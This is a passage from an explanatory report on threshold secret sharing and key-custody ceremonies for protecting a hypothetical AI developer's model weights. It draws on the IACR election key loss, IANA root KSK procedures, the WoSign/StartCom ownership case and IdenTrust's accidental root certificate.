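where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. Replacing a with the chance that a custodian is corrupt gives the chance of a corrupt quorum, meaning k custodians who could misuse the key together.

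The table assumes that each custodian has a 2% chance of being corrupt. The last column shows how many custodians have to refuse, or lose their shares, before the rest can no longer use the key.

| Threshold | Each custodian available | Enough custodians available | Corrupt quorum | Number who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 95% | 95% | 2% | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 95% | 85.7% | 0.0008% | 1 |
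| 2-of-3 | 95% | 99.3% | 0.12% | 2 |
| 3-of-7 | 90% | 99.98% | 0.026% | 5 |
| 4-of-7 | 90% | 99.7% | 0.0005% | 4 |
| 5-of-7 | 90% | 97.4% | 0.0000065% | 3 |

Requiring all three holders to act is less reliable than trusting one person, because if any one of them is ill, asleep or careless, the group cannot act. Requiring only two of the three makes a corrupt quorum about 150 times more likely, but the chance is still only about 1 in 845. This two-of-three threshold is both more reliable and less vulnerable to corruption than a single holder. With seven holders, raising the threshold from three to five makes collusion extremely unlikely, but the holders then fail to assemble a quorum about once in 39 attempts instead of once in 5,700.

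Shamir suggests n = 2k − 1, where n is the number of shares and k is the number needed to reconstruct the key. With seven custodians, this means any four can reconstruct it. The key then survives the destruction of any three shares, and it stays secret even if thieves obtain three of the remaining four. This is a reasonable default when nobody knows whether loss or theft is the greater danger.

It is often clear whether being unable to use a key would do more harm than its misuse, and the threshold can be set accordingly. If a hypothetical developer cannot open its backups for a day, this does little harm, but a thief who decrypts them has the weights permanently. A 5-of-7 threshold, which requires any five of seven holders to act together, is therefore sensible for the wrapping key. A fix to a failing safeguard may be urgent, which favours 3-of-7 for the key that signs it. Stopping a dangerous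 system may call for an even lower threshold.

Nobody can confidently measure a 2% chance of corruption, so the figures are useful for comparing thresholds but not as forecasts.

A developer should also check how many people are needed to reach the threshold, since one person may hold several shares. Shamir describes a variant with a threshold of three in which ordinary executives have one share each, vice-presidents two and the president three, so the president can sign alone.

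### Custodians who fail together

The formula assumes that each custodian's absence or dishonesty is independent of the others'. This is false when custodians share an employer, travel together or use the same device.

If three custodians work for the same company, and there is a 0.5% chance that its management puts irresistible pressure on all of them, the chance of a corrupt 3-of-3 quorum rises more than 600-fold, from 0.0008% to about 0.5%. Recruiting a fourth and fifth custodian from the same company would barely reduce that chance. Custodians who travel together can also become unavailable together, for example if all seven are on the same delayed flight. If there is a 1% chance that a faulty batch of smartcards disables every share, a 3-of-7 threshold would fail at nearly 60 times the rate in the table.

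A real election shows how easily trustees can lose their independence. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, ordinary citizens served as trustees for a small deployment of the voting software ElectionGuard. According to Benaloh and colleagues, they used devices that somebody else had supplied with the software already installed. Afterwards the devices, and thumb drives containing copies of the keys, went into safes that the election administrator controlled, which gave one person custody of everything needed to meet the threshold.

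The Swiss Post voting system does more to separate its keys. Four are on machines that each run a different operating system, so a flaw in one system does not expose all four, and the cantons hold other keys. But the teams that run the four machines all seem to answer to Swiss Post.

Benaloh and colleagues also identify a reason why organisers undermine their own arrangements. If a volunteer loses a key, people will probably blame the organiser and the technology supplier, so both have an incentive to keep copies of all the keys. The operations staff at an AI developer would have the same incentive, perhaps a stronger one, because they would have to explain to customers why the service could not restart.

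Some of these problems can be fixed by specifying which combinations of custodians are allowed to act. *Secret Sharing* poses a problem about nine people in three subcommittees, where a majority of each subcommittee must be present. A 6-of-9 threshold fails because two complete subcommittees could act without the third. One solution is to divide the secret into three parts, all of them required, and then divide each part 2-of-3 within one subcommittee. If each subcommittee represents a different employer, no two employers can act without the third. If each person is available 95% of the time, enough people will be available to recover the secret about 97.8% of the time.

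Dividing a key cannot help if all nine holders take orders from the same person. In discussing bribery and coercion, Porechna similarly concedes that the threshold relies on the members' independence, which no cryptography can replace.

### How cryptographers lost their own election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) runs several of the leading conferences in cryptography. From 17 October to 16 November 2025, its members voted online to fill seven posts: president, vice president, treasurer, secretary and three directors (IACR, 2025). The previous year's election, for three posts, drew 932 votes, according to IACR's board minutes.

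The association used Helios, a voting system that encrypts each ballot and lets outsiders check the count. The three members of the election committee were trustees, and each held part of the key material. All three had to take part to decrypt the result, so that no two trustees could secretly read individual votes or determine the outcome.

When voting ended, two trustees uploaded their parts of the decryption, but the third could not. The public Helios page showed that one part was missing. IACR announced on 21 November that the trustee had "irretrievably lost" a private key, which it called an honest mistake. Without the third part, it was technically impossible for IACR to obtain or verify the result.

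The association declared the election void and started a new one the same day, with the same candidates and electoral roll, to run until 20 December. It also made three changes:

- Two of the three trustees would be enough to decrypt the result.
- All trustees would receive a clear written procedure to follow before and during the election.
- Michel Abdalla, the association's president, would replace Moti Yung, who had resigned as a trustee.

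IACR did not say in its announcement who had lost the key, but heise online's *WTF* identified Yung as the trustee whose key was missing. It also observed that IACR had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out.

Requiring all three trustees' keys was a poor trade, even with careful trustees. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key during an election, the election will fail about 3% of the time. Over ten elections, the chance of at least one failure is roughly one in four. A 2-of-3 threshold lowers that chance to about 0.3%, but it also lets two dishonest trustees read the votes.

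The software was partly to blame. The speakers on Security Cryptography Whatever's podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025) explained that the version of Helios in use did not support a 2-of-3 threshold, although other people had built versions that did. Benaloh and colleagues describe a workaround that needed no new software, in which three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy of his key to the person on his left. Everyone leaves with two of the three keys, so no trustee can decrypt the result alone, but any two can. The trustees of an earlier Helios election at the Belgian university UCLouvain backed up their keys on USB sticks.

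A written procedure is useful mainly if it makes trustees prove that they still have their keys before anyone depends on those keys. In an election, the trustees could decrypt one test message before voting opens and another during voting. Garg and colleagues built such a check into their backup system, which continually assures users that the custodians still hold their shares. Such checks matter most for keys that people seldom use, because otherwise nobody notices a missing share until they need it.

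The association's members could vote again. But if an AI developer deleted its other copies of a retired model and then lost too many shares of the wrapping key, it would have to train the model again.

### Routes that avoid the threshold

Dividing a key protects a power only if no one can exercise that power another way. In the systems that Porechna wants to improve, a rule engine counts the approvals and then signs with a master key. An attacker who takes over the rule engine or gets the master key can act without any approvals, no matter how many the policy requires.

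The invented developer has the same problem. With a 5-of-7 threshold on the wrapping key, any five of the seven custodians can decrypt the stored weights, which makes 21 possible groups, but the threshold removes none of the routes the investigator found in February. The identity administrator may even be able to assemble a quorum by herself, if resetting the custodians' accounts lets her use their shares.

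## Choosing the custodians and replacing them

A 5-of-7 threshold protects the hypothetical developer's wrapping key only if the seven custodians are independent and still have their shares when somebody needs them. The developer has to choose them carefully before 1 March. It also has to plan for replacing them, because most will leave over a decade.

### How IANA recruits outsiders

The custodians of the root KSK are volunteers from the internet's technical community. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names 14 Crypto Officers, seven for each of the two American sites where IANA keeps its equipment, and seven Recovery Key Share Holders, who serve both sites. IANA requires the three officers who activate a hardware security module to stay while it is active. Any five of the share holders can rebuild the key that protects the backups. They rarely travel, and each keeps a smartcard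 in a bank deposit box or somewhere similar between the yearly checks.

None of the 21 may have ties to ICANN, to PTI (the ICANN affiliate that operates the key) or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, candidates need integrity and sound judgement, and strong technical knowledge is not the main qualification. IANA also wants people from a wide range of countries and backgrounds. It runs a background check on each person it selects, then publishes their name and country of residence. The work is unpaid, although IANA offers travel costs and a stipend. An officer who attends no ceremony for a year can lose the role. IANA can fill vacancies from a backup list of 12 people.

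IANA chooses the outsiders itself, which is the weakest part of this arrangement. An operator that wanted compliant custodians could look for unaffiliated people who agreed with it. Publishing the names at least lets other people object. An AI developer that copies this arrangement should let somebody else make some of the appointments.

### Fifteen years in one seat

According to IANA's list, Lodrina Cherne replaced Robert Seastrom as Crypto Officer 4 at the eastern site in 2025. Seastrom had served since 2010. Officers have no fixed term, but IANA can make them retire after five years.

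IANA staggers these retirements to limit disruption and let experienced officers pass on what they know. It retires at most one long-serving officer per scheduled ceremony, and replacing anyone who resigns takes priority. The longest-serving officer leaves first. Among officers who have served equally long, the one who has attended the fewest ceremonies leaves first, which may be why Seastrom was the last of the eastern officers from 2010 to leave. At about two ceremonies a year, replacing all seven officers at one site takes three and a half years. The eastern site did it between 2022 and 2025.

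Most of the delay came earlier. According to IANA's published dates, no new officer joined either site from 2017 to 2021, and at the end of that period ten of the 14 officers had served since 2010. The pandemic probably explains some of this, since new officers have to test their keys at the site, but it can't explain the years before 2020. The retirement rule is optional, so IANA can easily put off applying it while every volunteer is willing to continue. Once a backlog exists, the limit of one retirement per ceremony makes it slow to clear. IANA can replace officers faster when they resign, and the objectives in its *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025) included replacing two western officers on the same day.

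The invented developer will have the same problem if it appoints all seven custodians on 1 March for five years each. It could instead give them first terms of two, three, four or five years, so that no more than two leave in any year. But staggering does not prevent a slow takeover. If the threshold is three and one custodian is replaced every six months, whoever controls the appointments can install a complete quorum in a little over a year.

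### Changing the lock or passing on the secret

A departing Crypto Officer has little to hand over, because the officer's smartcard stays in a deposit box inside a safe at the site and the officer takes home only keys to the box. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), the departing officer opens the box together with the ceremony administrator, a staff member who holds a second key. The departing and new officers both check the contents. Staff then replace the lock so that copies of the old key no longer work, and the new officer tests two new keys.

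A recovery share is stored on the card itself, so changing a lock would not protect it. The departing holder brings the card in its sealed bag, the administrator and a witness check the serial number, and the new holder inspects the bag for tampering. The new holder receives the same share, so the intact bag is the main evidence that the departing holder never copied it.

Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, held recovery share 7 from 2010 until his death in 2021, and David Lawrence took it over in 2022. IANA added steps for an unavailable share holder to its procedure in September 2021. Staff try to reach the holder or an emergency contact and get the card back. They can reassign the card only if it shows no sign of tampering. If they cannot establish who has had it, they should treat the share as compromised. Issuing new shares is much more work than reassigning a card, because IANA has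 to create a new master key, bring all seven holders together and load the key into every module that uses it.

The officers have less physical control than their title suggests. If an officer's key is unavailable, staff can force the box open in front of a witness, and IANA's published policy sets the PIN of every officer's smartcard to 11223344. In theory, the administrator, the internal witness and the staff who control the two safes could together collect three cards and activate a module with no officer in the building. The officers therefore don't make misuse impossible, but they make it very hard to hide, because it would leave broken boxes, opened bags and camera footage.

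This arrangement is reasonable for a signing key, which IANA can revoke after a theft, but it would be a poor one for model weights. The hypothetical developer's custodians should keep their shares off its premises.

### Refreshing the shares

With Shamir's scheme, custodians can change every share without changing the secret. They choose a random polynomial g(x) with g(0) = 0, and custodian i adds g(i) to her share. The secret stays the same because it is the original polynomial's value at 0, where g is 0.

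In the earlier modulo-17 example, the secret was 7 and the first three custodians held the shares 12, 4 and 0. Suppose g(x) = 5x + x². Then g(1) = 6, g(2) = 14 and g(3) = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. Adding these values to the old shares gives 18, 18 and 7, which reduce to new shares of 1, 1 and 7.

Now suppose custodian 1 resigned just before the refresh and secretly kept her old share of 12. The table uses the same multipliers as before: 3, −3 and 1.

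| Shares used | Calculation | Result modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Three new shares: 1, 1, 7 | 3 × 1 − 3 × 1 + 7 = 7 | 7, correct |
| Her old share with two new ones: 12, 1, 7 | 3 × 12 − 3 × 1 + 7 = 40 | 6, wrong |
| Three old shares: 12, 4, 0 | 3 × 12 − 3 × 4 + 0 = 24 | 7, correct |

If custodians 2 and 3 have only their new shares and combine them with custodian 1's old share, they get the wrong answer, and they cannot correct it without knowing g(1). Refreshing also protects against a thief who steals two shares this year and two more next year. With a refresh in between, he never has three shares from the same set.

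One person should not alone choose g, the polynomial used to update the shares, because anyone who knows it can update an old share. Each custodian can choose a random polynomial with no constant term and privately send every colleague the value for that colleague's share. Everyone then adds up the values they receive. A custodian who included a constant term would change the secret for the whole group, so the custodians also need a way to check each contribution.

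As the last row of the table shows, refreshing changes the shares but not the secret, so three old shares from the same set can still recover the secret for as long as it is in use. The method therefore depends on the remaining custodians destroying their old shares, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. If k old shares from one set may have survived, the custodians have to replace the key itself.

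If the same shares pass from person to person, former holders who kept copies could eventually have enough to rebuild the secret. Four of IANA's seven recovery shares have changed hands since 2010. If those shares had stayed the same throughout and every departing holder had kept a copy, a fifth departure would give former holders enough to rebuild the secret.

To replace the wrapping key, the hypothetical developer has to re-encrypt its stored weights under a new key and destroy every file the old key can decrypt. If it misses a backup, the old shares can still unlock it.

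### When the owner changes

A company can also change owners while every custodian stays in place. Refreshing the custodians' shares does not help in that case, because the same people still hold them and some now have a new employer.

Certificate authorities have dealt with this problem for years. These organisations check who controls a website and sign a certificate to confirm it. A browser accepts the certificate if the authority is on the browser maker's list of trusted authorities. Whoever controls an authority's root key can vouch for almost any website, so browser makers want to know who that is.

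Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tells certificate authorities they "SHALL NOT assume that trust is transferable". An authority must notify Mozilla before the ownership or control of its certificates or operations changes. Mozilla then assesses whether the change adds risk, for example by moving systems, replacing staff or interrupting audits. If it does, a public discussion follows, though a buyer who takes over a working authority and changes nothing important can usually avoid one. If Mozilla has unresolved concerns, the authority must stop issuing certificates until it has dealt with them.

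Stricter rules apply when another organisation takes over the operation or the equipment moves. The seller remains responsible for the private key until an auditor confirms the transfer. Before a physical move, the certificate authority stops issuing new certificates at the old site. Auditors watch the exchange of devices and authorisation keys, and the buyer cannot start issuing until it has shown Mozilla that its audits and systems are in place. The pause has little effect on websites because existing certificates still work. An AI developer could similarly stop releasing new model versions during a transfer while continuing to serve customers with the current one. It would still need a way to make urgent safety fixes.

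The duty to give notice is at least ten years old. Mozilla rewrote its section on changes of owner for version 3.1 of the policy, which took effect on 1 July 2026, and Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) lists clearer expectations about ownership among the changes. Rowley's *Legal transfer of ownership and MDSP* (2025) illustrated a gap in the previous wording with an invented deal. One company buys another's assets and runs the seller's certificate authority under a contract, but the equipment stays in the seller's data centre and the seller keeps control on paper. Rowley thought that the companies could do this without telling anyone. He suggested a notice period of at least 15 days and a list of events that would require notice, including taking over operations.

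Wilson (2026), in *MRSP 3.1*, proposed a replacement that also covers changes of control and the custody of keys. The final policy would probably apply to Rowley's deal, though it sets no minimum number of days. The database that browser makers share for these records has a similar policy, CCADB (2026), which defines an authority's owner as an organisation that is named on the certificate or that possesses or controls the key.

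Control can also spread without a sale. In 2026, the Japanese certificate authority SECOM reported that it had signed a certificate extending Chrome's trust to two authorities run by another company. It had not notified Chrome's root programme beforehand or obtained the required approval.

### How WoSign hid its purchase of StartCom

In 2015 WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, bought StartCom, an Israeli one, without telling Mozilla. *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom* (Markham, 2016) traces the purchase through public company registers. WoSign owned a new company in Hong Kong, which owned a new company in Britain. Around 1 November, the British company acquired all of StartCom's shares from 15 shareholders, and WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, became StartCom's sole director.

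None of this was illegal, but Mozilla's rules already required notice. When Mozilla's staff asked about the relationship in February 2016, Wang replied that StartCom's legal ownership had not changed. Markham also reports that StartCom made legal threats against a former employee who tried to draw attention to the matter. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* reports that WoSign described its 100% ownership as "an equity investment" even after the evidence was public.

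Investigators could tell who owned StartCom from the registers and who was running it from its certificates. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* explains that StartCom closed its website from 18 to 22 December 2015 for an upgrade. Afterwards, its certificates' serial numbers had the same odd pattern as WoSign's. StartCom had previously issued fewer certificates on Fridays and Saturdays, the Israeli weekend, but now it issued fewer on Saturdays and Sundays.

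StartCom also took on its new owner WoSign's practice of backdating certificates. From January 2016, authorities were not allowed to issue certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing cryptographic method, and browsers enforced this by checking the date on each certificate. Mozilla found 62 WoSign certificates dated Sunday 20 December 2015, with times spread across the day and night, although WoSign's staff normally approved that type by hand during working hours. Mozilla concluded that WoSign had backdated them. StartCom had issued two certificates with the same date to Tyro, an Australian payments company, even though StartCom's website was closed that day. WoSign later admitted to backdating and said that Wang had approved the Tyro certificates.

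In *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), Mozilla announced that Firefox would reject WoSign and StartCom certificates dated after 21 October 2016. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. In *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017), Mozilla said it planned to remove the companies' root certificates in January 2018.

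The case strongly supports requiring notice of a sale, but an AI developer's customers could not enforce such a rule the way Mozilla did, because a buyer who has the weights can run them without anyone's approval. Outsiders would also have much less evidence, since a model's answers do not carry serial numbers that reveal who operates it. The custodians would have to enforce the rule by withholding their shares from a new owner until they had examined the sale, which would work only if the new owner could not replace them.

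### Who should hold the shares of a frontier model

A developer can choose custodians from its staff, its board, outside trustees or a government body. Each has a different weakness.

| Candidate | Independence from the developer | Competence | Reachability | Exposure to legal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Low | High | Minutes, if on call | High, including from the employer |
| Directors | Moderate until a sale | Varies | Hours | High, with duties to the company |
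| Outside trustees | High, if others appoint them | Needs training | Hours to days | Lower, if spread across countries |
| Government body | High | Varies by agency | Minutes, if it has a duty desk | Hard to sue, but subject to political orders |

Employees understand the system and can tell a sensible request from a strange one. But their employer can dismiss them, and anyone who buys the company gains power over all of them at once. The threats against StartCom's former employee suggest how much an objector might risk.

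Directors can overrule a chief executive, which is useful if the chief executive is the problem. They do not protect against a new owner, who can replace them, as StartCom's change of director shows. They may also depend on an explanation of why an action is necessary from the same staff who want it.

Outside trustees are the best protection against the developer. IANA has shown that volunteers will do the job for many years, but it usually needs each officer only once or twice a year, on a date known in advance. Someone who has to stop an agent from deleting customers' files may have only minutes. Trustees are therefore much better suited to holding the wrapping key than to operating an emergency stop. They also need their own training and equipment, or they will end up like the election trustees in Idaho, whose keys went into the administrator's safes.

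Trustees spread across several countries are harder for any one government to compel. Only two of IANA's seven recovery share holders live in the United States, so an American court would struggle to force the other five to cooperate. But both of IANA's sites are in the United States, so a court could target the equipment instead. A developer with trustees on four continents and all its servers in one country would have the same weakness.

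A government body has no commercial reason to keep a dangerous model running, and it can keep staff on duty at night. However, it may want the model for its own purposes, and it could apply the legal pressure that the other custodians have to resist. Five shares would give it access to the weights, while one would let it take part in decisions without being able to act or block alone.

The hypothetical developer might choose two employees, one director, three trustees from different employers and countries, and one official. Under the 5-of-7 rule for the wrapping key, the three company insiders would need at least two outsiders to decrypt anything. Under the 3-of-7 rule for signing urgent fixes, the insiders could act alone at night, which is fast but also lets them sign an update that weakens a safeguard. The developer could prevent this by requiring one outside signature, but at least one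 outsider would then always have to be on call. This mix is a judgement, because IANA has experience only with outside volunteers and a key used on a predictable schedule.

If someone bought the developer, the two employees and the director would answer to the buyer. The buyer would still need shares from two of the other four custodians to access the weights, as long as the developer's contracts do not let a new owner replace those four.

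## Writing and running the handover ceremony

Now that the hypothetical developer has chosen its seven custodians, it needs a key ceremony to create a new wrapping key, divide it 5-of-7 and give each custodian a share, without anybody copying the key. The people in the room follow a script, a numbered list of actions with space beside each for the time and a witness's initials. The *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2018) from Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that runs internet infrastructure, has 28 pages and includes the exact commands to type.

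The root KSK ceremonies provide the best public examples. IANA publishes each script before the ceremony and an annotated copy afterwards. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) contains the materials from the 12 November 2026 session in Culpeper, Virginia.

Verisign holds the shorter-lived keys that sign the root zone's records. IANA uses the root KSK only to sign the set of keys for the coming quarter, which it does four times a year. Computers around the world use that signature to verify that Verisign's keys are genuine.

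### Who takes part

IANA's 2022 procedure requires at least nine people for a signing: an administrator, two internal witnesses, two safe controllers, three Crypto Officers and a system administrator. (IANA revised the procedure in 2024, according to its *Policies and Procedures* page.) IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* adds a second administrator, security staff, an outside auditor and someone from Verisign. IANA also tries to bring a fourth Crypto Officer in case one of the three cannot act.

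| Role | Contribution | What this person cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Performs most steps; holds the guard key needed for every deposit box | Enter the ceremony room; open a safe or an officer's box |
| Internal witness | Checks each step against the script; records deviations | Enter the ceremony room |
| Equipment safe controller | Knows the combination of the safe with the hardware security modules | Reach the safe; open the other safe |
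| Credentials safe controller | Knows the combination of the safe with the deposit boxes | Reach the safe; open any of the boxes |
| Crypto Officer | Holds the key to one deposit box | Enter the building's secure areas; open the box without the guard key; activate a module |
| System administrator | Runs the door controls and cameras; repairs equipment | Enter the ceremony room |
| Operations security staff | Write the script; bring in Verisign's request | Take away the results without a witness watching |
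| Auditor and other outside witnesses | Observe and attest | Go anywhere without an escort |

The administrator does nearly all the visible work but cannot enter the room without a witness. Nobody may control both safes or be a safe controller at both sites.

### The ceremony in order

Participants arrive about 90 minutes early for security checks, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling*. Fifteen minutes before the start, staff escort them in to sign an attendance sheet and take their seats. The live broadcast begins, and the administrator starts the script. In a separate script by Packet Clearing House, the administrator reads each step aloud before performing it. Once somebody announces that the step is complete, an outside witness writes down the time and initials the page.

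The safes stand in a cage that opens only from the ceremony room. Both spaces require dual occupancy: two authorised people must be present to enter and for as long as anyone is inside. When the administrator and the internal witness go into the cage, the second pair stays in the ceremony room with everyone else. One controller opens the equipment safe and the other opens the credentials safe. Each officer and the administrator then unlock a deposit box together, and the officer takes out a smartcard in a tamper-evident bag.

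The signing computer then starts from a disc that holds its whole operating system, *COEN*. IANA publishes the disc's contents along with their SHA-256 hash, a 64-character fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Reading 64 characters aloud invites mistakes, so in 2017 IANA added a list of words that stand for them. It told participants about the change in an email thread, *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 29 Changes* (James, 2017). In the same message, IANA included a script with every change highlighted and mentioned an outside company's review of the new signing software. It sent a link to the report when one recipient asked.

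A matching hash shows that the disc in the room is the one IANA published, but not that the published disc is harmless. *COEN* uses a reproducible build so that anyone can read the source code, assemble the system from it, and get the same hash, which confirms that the code they read is what runs in the ceremony.

The administrator connects a module, and three officers' cards are inserted one at a time to activate it. The administrator then loads Verisign's request from portable media. Verisign prepared this file a month or two earlier, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), and somebody could have replaced it with a request to sign the wrong keys. To guard against this, a Verisign representative whom the participants know can read out the file's hash, in person or over a loudspeaker, or the software can trace the request back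 to the previous one. The original instructions, *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter, Ljunggren and Lamb, 2010), required the hash to be read by telephone and did not let the ceremony continue if the hashes differed.

Most of a ceremony is spent checking that the right people are about to sign the right file with the right equipment, and the signing itself is quick. The November 2026 ceremony produced four signing logs, one for the planned step of a key rollover and three for postponing or reversing it. The session started at 18:00, and the times in the logs' file names run from 19:25 to 19:39 UTC.

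The administrator then exports the signatures and deactivates the module. Cards and equipment go into new bags, which participants sign and seal. Nobody may leave until everything is back in the safes. A routine session lasts about three hours. Afterwards the participants meet to discuss what IANA could improve.

A stop condition is of little use if everyone in the room knows that stopping would cause an outage. IANA can stop a ceremony because it plans for delays. It keeps the following day free for a second attempt, and it must hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter begins. The November session took place 50 days before, 17 days earlier than required.

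### Why the PIN is public

Several of IANA's rules that look careless or excessive make sense once one considers how each could fail. For example, the officers' cards share a published PIN. An officer who attends once or twice a year could easily forget a secret PIN, and a card with a forgotten PIN is as unusable as a lost card. Security depends instead on possession of the cards, which stay in the safe, and on the presence of the officers. A secret PIN would still help against staff who broke into the boxes, so IANA is giving up some protection for reliability.

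By contrast, the rules for new keys are very strict. IANA copies a new key, in encrypted form, onto two smartcards or backup modules for each site. It may not put the key into use until every copy is in a safe at its site. Otherwise, a fire at one site could destroy the only copies of a key the whole internet already relied on. IANA brought backup modules holding its newest key, KSK-2024, to the California site in July 2024, as its *Root KSK Ceremony 54* (2024) records. The key did not appear in the root zone until 11 January 2025, according to a presentation at DNS-OARC, a forum for operators of the name system.

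Staff in trusted roles carry the copies. Every courier initials each package and checks the bags on arrival. The couriers should not travel as a group. If they lose the chain of custody, meaning the unbroken record of who had each package, IANA has to treat the key as compromised and never use it, even if the package turns up an hour later with its seal intact.

This is stricter than the cryptography requires, since a thief would get only an encrypted copy. But the key is not in use yet, so IANA loses only the work of making another one. Once computers everywhere trust a key, replacing it takes years of preparation. The hypothetical developer's wrapping key is likewise easy to discard until it has encrypted something.

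### When the script goes wrong

IANA calls any departure from the script an exception. The cause may be an error in the script, a mistake by the administrator, a missing person or a broken device. Under IANA's procedure, the administrator alone decides what to do, after consulting the internal witness, and every exception counts as a security incident. In IANA's public description, however, the people in the room discuss the problem and agree on a plan, and the exception goes into the audit materials. If the ceremony cannot restart in time, the administrator reports it to the security staff, who must inform the committee that oversees the key.

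Exceptions are common. A Crypto Officer writing for LACNIC (2025), the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, reported that the 57th ceremony, in April 2025, was the first without an exception since the officer took up the role two years earlier. The participants are experienced and repeat much the same procedure every quarter, so a developer holding its first ceremony should expect several exceptions.

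A record full of small exceptions is reassuring in one way, because it suggests the witness is paying attention and writing things down. A long series of perfect ceremonies would worry me more if the witness worked for the administrator. If an organisation punishes staff for exceptions, they will soon record fewer of them.

### How IdenTrust created a root certificate by accident

A ceremony can have a script, a rehearsal and a witness and still produce the wrong result. The certificate authority IdenTrust keeps a root key for rare occasions and uses it to sign certificates for intermediate authorities, which do the daily work. In spring 2024 it wanted to create one new intermediate certificate. Mozilla Bugzilla's *IdenTrust*, the public incident thread, contains the company's report and outsiders' questions. IdenTrust's first notice dated the ceremony 30 April, but the full report gives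 29 April, with times in US Mountain time:

- **16 April:** An operator created the certificate in a test environment. A linter, which is a program that checks certificates for errors, raised no problems, and IdenTrust approved the certificate for production.
- **29 April, 13:45:** The real ceremony began.
- **15:00:** The operator typed the wrong parameter into a program that IdenTrust had written to create both root and intermediate certificates. The program made a new, malformed root certificate.
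- **15:05:** The operator began again with the right parameter and got the intermediate certificate.
- **16:06:** The operations team told the company's compliance staff.
- **3 May:** IdenTrust disclosed both certificates and published its first notice.
- **7 May:** It revoked the accidental root certificate in another ceremony.

The accidental certificate used the same key pair as a root that browsers already trusted. It probably endangered nobody. IdenTrust never put it into service, one participant in the thread considered it unusable, and another doubted that it broke any rule. But a trusted key had signed something nobody had approved, which a ceremony is supposed to prevent.

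IdenTrust described the mistake as an unintentional deviation from the script, so the script presumably had the right command, but nothing stopped the operator from typing a different one. The rehearsal had tested the certificate, but not what the operator typed on the day. The witness noticed the wrong command only after it had run.

The review had also missed that the *intended* certificate contained a field that industry rules forbid. Martijn Katerbarg, a participant in the thread, pointed this out, and IdenTrust agreed and revoked that certificate too. The second attempt had followed the script correctly, but the error was already in the approved design.

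Katerbarg also asked who had decided to try again after five minutes. IdenTrust replied that the operator and the witness had paused, discussed the error and agreed to continue with the approved script. That was too hasty, because the two had just made the mistake together and were poorly placed to judge it. The compliance staff did not hear about it for another hour.

IdenTrust's first lesson was to give witnesses regular reminder training. Mathew Hodson objected that they had surely been trained already, and suggested having the ceremony automatically run the command that had passed the rehearsal. IdenTrust instead split its program into one for root certificates and one for intermediates, so that staff choose the right one before the ceremony begins. It also evaluated the ceremony tool of Let's Encrypt, another certificate authority, and decided that switching would bring no significant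 improvement.

Separate programs are much better than more training, because they remove the choice that went wrong. Hodson's proposal would prevent more kinds of error, since an operator can mistype other things. Let's Encrypt puts ceremony settings in configuration files and publishes examples with their expected output beforehand for comment. Outsiders could then spot a forbidden field before the key signs it.

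### A model script for the wrapping key

The hypothetical developer schedules its ceremony for 22 February, a week before the handover, and keeps 23 February free. Ten people attend: an administrator, a witness, a safe controller and all seven custodians. The administrator is an engineer from the new control unit who is not a custodian. The witness comes from another department and has no other task.

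The administrator types each command but presses Enter only after the witness has compared the screen with the script and said "agreed". At IdenTrust, this would have given the witness a chance to speak up before the certificate was created. The commands are invented, and each is a small program on the disc that takes no options. The team has rehearsed with the same disc and a spare module.

| Step | Actor | Exact action | Expected result | Stop if |
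|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Witness | Start both cameras and check everyone's photo identification against the list | Ten people identified; both cameras recording | Anyone is missing or a camera fails |
| 2 | Safe controller | Open the safe and read out the bag numbers of the laptop, disc and module | Numbers match the log; seals intact | A number differs or a bag is damaged |
| 3 | Two outside trustees | Compute the disc's SHA-256 hash, each on their own laptop, and read it aloud | Both match the hash in the script | Either hash differs |
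| 4 | Administrator | Show that the ceremony laptop has no network cable or wireless card, then start it from the disc | The screen lists no network connection | It lists one |
| 5 | Administrator | Connect the module, read out its serial number and run `list-keys` | Number matches the maker's letter; no keys | The number differs or a key is present |
| 6 | Administrator | Run `new-key` | One 256-bit key and its fingerprint, which everybody writes down | The module shows anything else |
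| 7 | Each custodian | Insert an empty card when `split-key` asks for it | Seven shares with a threshold of five | A card fails or the numbers differ |
| 8 | Administrator | Run `erase-key`, then `list-keys` | No keys | A key remains |
| 9 | Custodians 1 to 5 | Insert their cards for `join-key`; the administrator runs `seal-test` on a sentence that custodian 1 dictates, then `erase-key` | Fingerprint matches step 6; the sentence is unreadable | The fingerprint differs |
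| 10 | Custodians 3 to 7 | Insert their cards for `join-key`; the administrator runs `open-test`, `erase-key` and `list-keys` | The sentence is readable again; no keys remain | The sentence is garbled or a key remains |
| 11 | Each custodian | Seal the card in a numbered bag and sign the seal | The witness has recorded seven numbers | A custodian has lost sight of a card |
| 12 | Safe controller | Seal the laptop, disc and module in new bags and lock them in the safe | The witness has recorded the numbers and tried the handle | Anything is missing; nobody leaves |
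| 13 | Witness | Read out every deviation and ask for objections | All ten people sign the script | Anyone objects; the key stays out of use |
| 14 | Each custodian | Store the card off the premises and report the bag's number and condition by noon on 28 February | Seven reports of intact bags | A report is missing or a bag is damaged; make a new key |

Any of the ten people can call a stop, a deliberate change from IANA's rule that the administrator decides. The administrator, the witness and someone who was not in the room must all agree to restart, so that the first two cannot talk each other into a quick second attempt out of embarrassment. If the stop comes after step 6, the administrator erases the key and the custodians destroy their cards before they leave.

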